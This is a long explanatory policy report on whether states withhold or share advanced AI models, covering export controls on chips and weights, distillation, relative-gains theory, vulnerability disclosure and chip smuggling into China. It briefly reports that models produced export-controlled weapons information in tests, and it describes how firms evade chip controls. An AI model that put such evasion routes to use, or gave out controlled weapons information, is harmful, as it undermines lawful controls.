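# Whether states withhold or share advanced AI, and how governments come to depend on it

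## What a state can withhold or share

The AI that now worries governments is mostly general-purpose models, which companies train on huge quantities of data until they can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies can do it. A model that drafts contracts can also look for security flaws in a power company's software, so governments have begun to ask who else should have it. A state with frontier developers can try to keep their models at home, lend the models to allies, or let the developers sell them abroad or release them in full to the world. A state without such developers has to get a model from elsewhere and then worry about keeping it.

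The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that determine how much importance it gives to different parts of its input, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. Some companies keep their weights to themselves and sell hosted access, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send the model requests. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

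As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available model is Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) gives it 368 points on an index that allows comparison over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, has 323. Raschka measures how far each model lags from the day a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing models, puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report.

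A leader's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Raschka's figures approximate this by measuring how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, but the follower may take more or less time than that to reach where the leader is now. The figures also grow by a day every day until the follower's next release. Kimi, for example, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

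### Withholding, secrecy and safety restrictions

Withholding means denying others a capability one has, or access to it. Critics call it hoarding. Sharing means giving others the capability or access to it, including through a sale or a conditional loan. Much sharing takes the form of revocable access, which the supplier or its government can later end.

A state or company that keeps a capability secret prevents others from knowing that it exists, whereas a state can withhold a model that is publicly known. A safety restriction denies a capability to everyone, including the state's own citizens, because it is considered too dangerous in anyone's hands. In practice, an order to withhold can have the effect of a safety restriction, as one did for a time in 2026. In June of that year the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company switched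 both off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

### The layers of AI capability

A state can share or withhold AI only as separate layers: chips, computing time, model weights, use of a running model, knowledge of how to build one, and the results of tests on it. These layers behave very differently once someone else has them.

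| Layer | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the owner keep others out? | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, short of building a chip industry | Largely, though smugglers get some through | Hardly ever |
| Remote compute | No | Yes, if the operator knows who the customer is | Yes, by closing the account |
| Weights | Yes, like any file | Only while the file stays private | No |
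| Hosted access | Not the model itself, but its outputs can train an imitator | Partly, since users can disguise who and where they are | Yes, within hours |
| Know-how | Yes, by learning it | Partly, through rules on staff | No |
| Test results | Yes | Yes, while few people have them | No |

A country that dominates the supply of AI chips can ration them, because chips are physical goods and buying them does not teach the buyer how to make them. Knowing where the chips end up is harder. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, although nobody knows how many. It favours a system in which servers at known locations send signals to each chip and use the replies to estimate where it is, with physical inspections to follow up. The paper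 expects this system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says its shortcomings have received too little attention. The system could also only locate a missing chip, so someone would still have to recover it.

A foreign company can also use chips in someone else's data centre over a network, which is called remote compute. The operator can cut off access at any time, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls the hardware, requiring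 a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Unlike chips, weights can be copied at almost no cost. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit or expel particular users, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and shut the model down, but it loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). A hosting platform can still remove its own copy, which deters casual users, but determined users can find the file elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repair on a downloaded copy. The review sets out seven degrees of openness, from a model that outsiders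 cannot use at all to one whose weights, data and code are free to use for any purpose. The owner can withdraw access only at the degrees where the weights cannot be downloaded, and loses this control if someone steals the weights.

Hosted access gives the supplier much firmer control, but users keep the answers they receive, and some answers are sensitive in themselves. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that US arms-export law would probably control, in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, so the tests show that the problem exists but give little indication of its size.

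Users can also copy some of a stronger model's ability by sending it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. A supplier that discovers distillation can close the accounts involved, but it cannot take back the ability the other model has already gained.

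Know-how is mostly in the heads of engineers, who take it with them when they change jobs or countries. A state can restrict who works on what, and laboratories can screen staff and log their use of internal models. But such restrictions hurt a state whose own laboratories depend on foreigners. Foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce, and Rozenshtein warns that a control covering only model weights could shut out some of the researchers the government needs to repair a dangerous model.

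Test results are the smallest layer of what a state can withhold or share. They record what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, which is equally useful to people defending against the model and people who want to abuse it. The Law Reform Institute published its general finding but withheld the categories of weapon it had tested, to avoid providing a guide. Withholding details works as long as few people know them, but a result can't be taken back once a rival has read it.

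Users of a hosted model risk losing access because the supplier can end it. A ministry that has organised its work around such a model depends on it if the ministry could not replace it quickly or cheaply after the model failed or the supplier withdrew it. Downloaded weights reduce this dependence because no one can switch them off remotely. The ministry would still need chips to run them, and it could not be sure that the developer would publish the next version.

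### Companies as owners

Most of what a state might withhold or share belongs to companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts this with nuclear energy. The US government built nuclear weapons first, in the Manhattan Project, and let private firms into civilian nuclear power a decade later. Commercial firms have led AI development from an early stage, while everyone is still finding out what the technology can do. Companies therefore make some of the most important decisions about access. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, the company itself decided against releasing the model publicly.

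A government that wants a different decision has several ways to get one. It can require a licence for foreign sales. It can also use its purchasing to create demand for safe and secure systems, as CNAS recommends. Emerging US procurement standards go further and require irrevocable rights of government use. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets this as a demand for something like open weights, because the government is uneasy that the vendor of a closed model can change or withdraw the service on its own. A government can also issue an order or something close to one. The same paper discusses a US government threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for the national defence. Officials can also make a request, which a company can refuse.

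How well these methods work depends partly on the market. CNAS argues that if one provider became too big to fail, the government could lose much of its leverage over it. But access to powerful models is harder to control when there are many providers, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. These methods also work only on companies within the government's reach, which it extends mainly through export law.

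### How an export control works

An export control is a law requiring government permission before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners. China has such controls and drew up a draft list in 2026, but most disputes so far involve the American system. Its main rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

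An exporter must first establish whether the regulations cover the item. BIS's *Part 734* applies them to everything located in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is now. They also cover many foreign-made goods if controlled American components make up more than a quarter of their value (a tenth for a few destinations), and some goods that foreign plants make with specified American technology. This is how Washington can regulate a chip made in Taiwan. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on whether it is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

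Technology and software generally fall outside the regulations if the public can already obtain them and pass them on without restriction. So does fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. Weights that a company has posted for anyone to download would seem to count as published too, so the regulations would stop applying at about the point when the weights can no longer be recalled.

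BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without waiting for a change to the list. It does this by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that they often precede a public rule.

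"Export" also covers more than shipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows controlled design files to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats the files as exported to India, even if they never leave the building. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* gives the reason that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule does not count US citizens and permanent residents as foreign. A similar rule applies abroad. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, a firm in one country that has received the technology may need a further licence before letting an employee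 from another country work with it.

These rules suit chips best and weights reasonably well. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit among the things a model consists of or produces. But weights have no settled place on the control list, because in May 2025 BIS rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given them one. The rules are hardest to apply to hosted access. A person who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call that a release of technology. Even sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, is not a deemed export under the regulations, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. But if a rival can use distillation to rebuild part of a model from enough replies, access begins to resemble a slow release of the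 model.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export jurisdiction to the remote use of controlled American technology from abroad, evidently because it thought existing law was insufficient. The order to Anthropic five months later still relied on export law, in a way that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented. If that reading of the law prevails, the company running the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use it. The company would then need to know each user's nationality and location, because a reply that a Canadian in Canada may freely receive could be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Companies have no reliable way to find this out, especially when users have reason to lie.

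## The argument for withholding

A state that withholds an advanced model gives up sales and influence at once, in return for an advantage over its rivals that it may or may not get. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a state power over its rivals.
2. The leading state's lead is large enough to matter.
3. Withholding makes that lead last longer.
4. The extra lead is worth more than the trade, goodwill and influence that the state loses by withholding.

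All four have to hold. Even a state with a powerful model and a long lead would be wrong to withhold the model if doing so wouldn't slow its rivals down. Much also depends on who wants the model, since one that a state would be foolish to sell to a military rival may be quite safe to sell to an ally.

### Power over rivals

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) assumes that AI is an instrument of national power, as air forces have been for a century, and accepts that others can reasonably dispute this. The best evidence for it so far comes from hacking. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model it had kept from the public. The makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the AI competition between the United States and China. An intelligence agency with the same model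 could have used such bugs to break into computers. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. The company also expects that a government could deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) argues in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, that national power depends more on a country's ability to spread breakthroughs through its economy, which he calls diffusion capacity, than on its ability to make them. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, because nearly every sector can use them. On his reading of past industrial revolutions,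 the countries that came out ahead were those that adopted the new technologies most widely, whether or not they had a monopoly on the newest inventions. He warns that analysts who counted breakthroughs after the Second World War overrated the Soviet Union, because it was much better at inventing things than at putting them to use.

Ding tested the idea on China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, compared with 26.9 for the United States. If Ding is right, a government that guards its best model is protecting the less valuable asset, and would do better to help small firms use AI. His figures are old, and his estimate in the same testimony that Chinese language models were years behind no longer holds.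 But his thesis is about the use of technology rather than its invention, so Chinese laboratories catching up in models would not refute it.

Ding limits his claim to long-run economic competition and says it has less bearing on military power, though he notes that the first army to field a new system may be slow to get it to all its units. But hacking needs very little diffusion. A small unit with one strong model could do great damage while most of the country's firms had hardly begun to use AI. The premise is therefore well supported for hacking, but much weaker as a general claim that the country with the best model will dominate the others.

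### The size of the lead

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic said that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and that it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If an American company then released a breakthrough model in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. To secure that lead, Anthropic called on the United States and its allies to stop Chinese laboratories from using American chips that are smuggled or housed in foreign data centres, and from distilling American models. It expected the lead to be self-reinforcing, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods, and because AI models are taking over more of the research.

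The paper also defends a long lead on safety grounds. When laboratories are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Stafford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a formal model of technology races, in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. So a lead could be useful even if the leader never used it against anyone, provided the leader spent some of the time on safety, which having a lead does not guarantee.

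Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells closed models, and rules against distillation would protect them from imitators. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the paper's third request, that Washington promote American AI abroad, would widen its market. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the 12 to 24 months are an interested party's statement of what might be possible, not a forecast. The paper also supports withholding only from China and a few others, and Anthropic wants to sell to nearly everyone else.

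The obvious objection is that the present lead is short. Raschka's December figures put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best closed one. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, also considers the gap narrow and notes that a researcher has used Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to discover new software vulnerabilities. This matters more than an index score because once anyone can download a model that finds serious flaws, the leader is no longer the only one with that ability, even if its own model finds more of them.

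Whether a three-month lead is enough depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI to generations of fighter aircraft, where a small fleet of the newest type can beat a larger fleet of a much older one. But a generation of aircraft stays in service for decades, while a rival may match a new AI model within three months. In that time a software company can fix the worst flaws in its products, though many of its customers will take longer to install the fixes. No army can reorganise itself that quickly, and an economy would take even longer. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply around the world.

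### Making the lead last

A state that leads in AI can try to slow its rivals by denying them chips, the model itself, or the use of it. Heads of Chinese laboratories complain of a chip shortage, although how much American controls have slowed them is disputed. The argument for also denying rivals use of the model is that they can distil it and use it in their own AI research. A laboratory that loses access has to use a weaker model for both.

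Just Security objects that keeping Mythos from the public only gains time. OpenAI and Google will probably develop similar models, and Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American ones within months. A defender of withholding can accept this, having claimed only that withholding gains time. The dispute is then about how much time, and nobody can observe how fast a rival would have moved if the leader had shared.

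The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to expect little from secrecy. Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, reasoning from this case, expects the key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate and rival teams to stay close behind, even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. Chips do not leak in the same way, so Ord's point applies mainly to secrecy about how to build a model and much less to rationing the hardware.

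Few owners keep a model entirely to themselves, either. They share it with partners, each of which could leak it. Suppose that a state shares a model with 15 partners, and that each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^15, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. To bring that below 10%, the state would need partners with less than a 0.7% chance each. If the partners all rely on the same contractor, their risks are no longer independent. The chance of at least one leak is then lower than 26% if each partner's risk is still 2%, but a single break-in could expose several of them at once.

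Although the 2% figure is invented, the danger of a leak is real. According to Just Security, at least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The harm from such a leak depends on whether the intruder can only use the model or has obtained its weights, which the owner cannot take back.

### What the extra lead is worth

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a state leads by six months and could extend this to nine by refusing to let foreigners use its model. It would give up nine months of foreign use for three more months of lead, so withholding makes sense only if a month of lead is worth more than three months of foreign use. If withholding added only one month of lead for the same loss, that month would have to be worth more than nine months of foreign use. The state loses even more if foreign customers switch to a rival's model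 and stay with it.

What a month of lead is worth depends on how much a state cares about being ahead of others, as opposed to being better off itself. Scholars of international relations have argued about this for decades under the name of relative gains. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), pointed out that states have no government above them to protect them. When two of them could both profit from a deal, each has to ask which will profit more, because the other might turn its larger share into military power and use it against the first. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), put the idea into a formula:

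U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from the deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If selling access to a model is worth 3 to the seller and 5 to the buyer, U is 3 − 2k, and the seller will refuse if k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be high between enemies and low between allies. A state may therefore sell to an ally but refuse the same sale to an enemy, even though it would earn the same from both.

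Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the worry about relative gains fades as the number of states grows. His argument applies even to a state that cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states. In a world of two states, a deal that gives each of them 1 leaves that state no further ahead. In a world of sixteen, the same deal gives it 1 while the other fifteen gain an average of one fifteenth, so it comes out well ahead. A state that refuses all deals falls behind those that trade with one another. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the worry to how much states lose by fighting. The states in his model want only to be well off in the end, but one that falls behind in the first round may face an attack in the second. They cannot safely let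 a rival gain more if the losses from war are small enough to make attacking worthwhile, but they can cooperate despite unequal gains if those losses are too large.

Snidal's reply has limited force against withholding advanced AI from China. China is the only country besides the United States with strong frontier laboratories, and Snidal acknowledged that relative gains matter most when two powers dominate. His reply is much stronger against withholding from other countries, because refusing to sell to Japan or Brazil does little to keep China behind unless the model would leak to China from there.

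Powell's reply is more reassuring about war, which nuclear weapons would make ruinous for the two countries, than about hacking. Hacking is cheap, states do it in peacetime, and it is the area with the strongest evidence that AI gives power over rivals. A state might reasonably feel safe from invasion and still refuse to give its rival a better tool for breaking into its power stations.

The goodwill a state loses by withholding AI is harder to estimate than the lost sales. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower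 was vulnerable to the other. Anthropic expects the opposite for AI, with the best prospects for safety talks when the United States is far ahead. One nuclear precedent cannot settle the matter, but when a paper refers to locking in a lead, Beijing has the same reason for suspicion that Moscow had.

### When to hide a capability and when to show it

A state that decides not to share a capability must still decide whether to reveal that it exists. Most weapons still work after an enemy learns of them, but *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes a class of clandestine capabilities that may stop working altogether, because they exploit a weakness that the enemy can repair once it finds out. Secrecy preserves such a capability for use in war but prevents it from deterring the enemy.

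*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines how states decide whether to hide or reveal military capabilities in peacetime. In an interview with the journal *International Security* (2021), Austin Long said a state should ask whether it has other ways of doing the same thing, and how quickly the rival could fix the weakness the capability exploits. A state should hide a unique capability that the rival could easily counter. It can reveal one of many, especially if the rival would need years to respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States disclosed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic, because doing so exposed a Soviet lie. The ability to intercept this traffic was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

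A state may hide a capability at one time and reveal it at another. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would soon find a remedy. Then John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to them, and they built longer-range missiles so that they could keep the submarines close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability. Admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines, and they wanted it to see how hard the competition would be. Long thinks that revealing a capability works best in a slow rivalry like this, because in a crisis the rival can back down, repair its weaknesses and return two years later.

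Secrecy also has a military drawback. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's study, Holmes (2020) warns that a weapon nobody can practise with may perform badly when it is needed. He recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked and, according to one of the deception's architects, fed them false technical information.

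By these tests, an AI model and the software flaws it finds call for different treatment. The owner of a strong new model can announce it, and perhaps discourage competitors, without revealing a particular weakness that a rival could repair. But the announcement may also encourage competitors by proving that such a model is possible. A particular software flaw is fully a clandestine capability, because the software's makers can fix it with a few lines of code once they learn of it.

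### A working rule for software flaws

Since 2010, the United States has had the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding what to do with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not repaired. The government can tell the maker, or it can keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military hacking, which leaves everyone who uses the software exposed in the meantime.

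Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that finds the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the board, which include agencies that hack and agencies that defend. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the case every year. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are already exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

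A revised charter in 2017 made disclosure the default unless an agency can show an overriding need to use the flaw. The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but outsiders can't check this. In fiscal year 2023 the board disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new submissions and 10 from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The appendix does not give the number it kept. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or gets from a foreign government on similar terms, are not reviewed. The rules are policy, not law, so a president can change the default, and most agencies did not follow them for the first three years.

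AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is valuable only until someone else finds it, and *Zero Day* cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) suggests that AI could reduce the stock of secret flaws by finding them faster. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) argues that the coming surge in discoveries calls for changes to the process. The White House has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects reports of flaws from across industry and passes information about threats and repairs to defenders (Inside Privacy, 2026).

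Governments could borrow parts of this process for AI models. An agency that wanted to withhold a model would have to justify it to other agencies with different interests, and the board would have to reconsider as soon as a rival had something similar. But disclosing a flaw leads to its repair, whereas releasing a model helps attackers as well as defenders. Lending the model first to people who repair software would be closer to disclosure. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, describes the company's loan of Mythos to selected organisations as an attempt at a private version of the government's process. The timetable would also have to change, since a model with a three-month lead would lose it long before the first annual review.

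## Whether withholding chips slows a rival

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, so these controls are the longest-running test of whether withholding prolongs a lead. They may have left China with less computing power, slowed the development of its models, or pushed it to make better chips of its own. The evidence is much better on some of these effects than on others.

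### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment and computers containing such chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

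CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two mistakes in the design. BIS put too much weight on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. A manufacturer could get under the limit by understating the speed, or by selling a chip whose speed the buyer could change later. BIS also underestimated how much a company could do by running many weaker chips together, even though this is inefficient.

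BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. It also began to control sales to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly out of concern that chips were reaching China through those regions, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the controls to most of the world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. All other countries faced caps. A company in this middle group could receive about 1,700 of Nvidia's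 H100 chips a year without a licence, and each country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Big cloud companies with trusted status could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

The rule was meant to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries while letting ordinary trade continue. But it put India, Israel and Poland in the middle group, and partners and industry protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

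The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) next loosened the controls, in January 2026. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips below certain limits on performance and memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and now decides case by case if the applicant meets a set of conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The bureau justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better frontier models.

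### The rule of November 2026

Throughout these years, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption by controlling the chips that go into data centres that rent out computing power. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

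Suppose an operator in Japan orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore. The seller first has to know who the customer is. If the Singapore company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, the rule treats the company as if it were based there.

The next step is to work out whether the customer will get "significant" computing power, which means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Japanese operator, with 1,000, is over it. The chips still count together if the operator spreads them over several sites but runs those sites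 as one linked system. The threshold is low compared with the Diffusion Rule's, which let a company in the middle group have more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

A licence is needed only if the party exporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the planned use. But the rule covers later changes in use, so an operator that bought its chips for Japanese customers can't simply hand them over to Chinese ones. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

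A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted from these countries. Qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the sales. Carnegie warned in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would probably shift smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's inclusion suggests that American officials share this worry.

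One large gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the authority to close it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

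### China's computing power

Chinese companies found ways round the controls early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, and that SenseTime, another AI company, was accused of buying banned components through intermediaries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), whose title presents this accusation as fact, reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

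Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server's power, that is 750,000 to a million chips, or at least 15 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country over three years.

The firm relies partly on private sources, but some of its evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sends its exports, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. This mismatch shows only that servers reach China through other countries, and many of these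 servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China.

The prices are stronger evidence, because the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more that year. Some of it may have been legal, because BIS began to consider licences for chips like the H200 in 2026. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that smuggling is a marginal problem.

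Smuggling and rental also make it hard to say what share of the world's computing power each country has. A count based on sales records will include a server sold to Malaysia and smuggled into China in Malaysia's total. A chip in Thailand that Moonshot rents could reasonably count as Thai or Chinese, and Moonshot could lose access to it within months under the November rule. The American share is larger than the Chinese share, but the size of the Chinese share depends heavily on how smuggled and rented chips are counted.

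Despite the leaks, the controls have almost certainly left China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Egan (2025), in the CNAS paper *Global Compute and National Security*, uses this remark to argue that computing power still matters. The black market supports Liang's claim. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Companies would have no reason to pay smugglers or take the legal risk if they could order the same chips from Nvidia.

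Supply tightened further in November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring its overseas partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, by Downing's account. Afterwards, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks put loans for such projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to related coverage in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A fall in price is what one would expect if the rule had pushed large customers out of the market, though prices move for many reasons.

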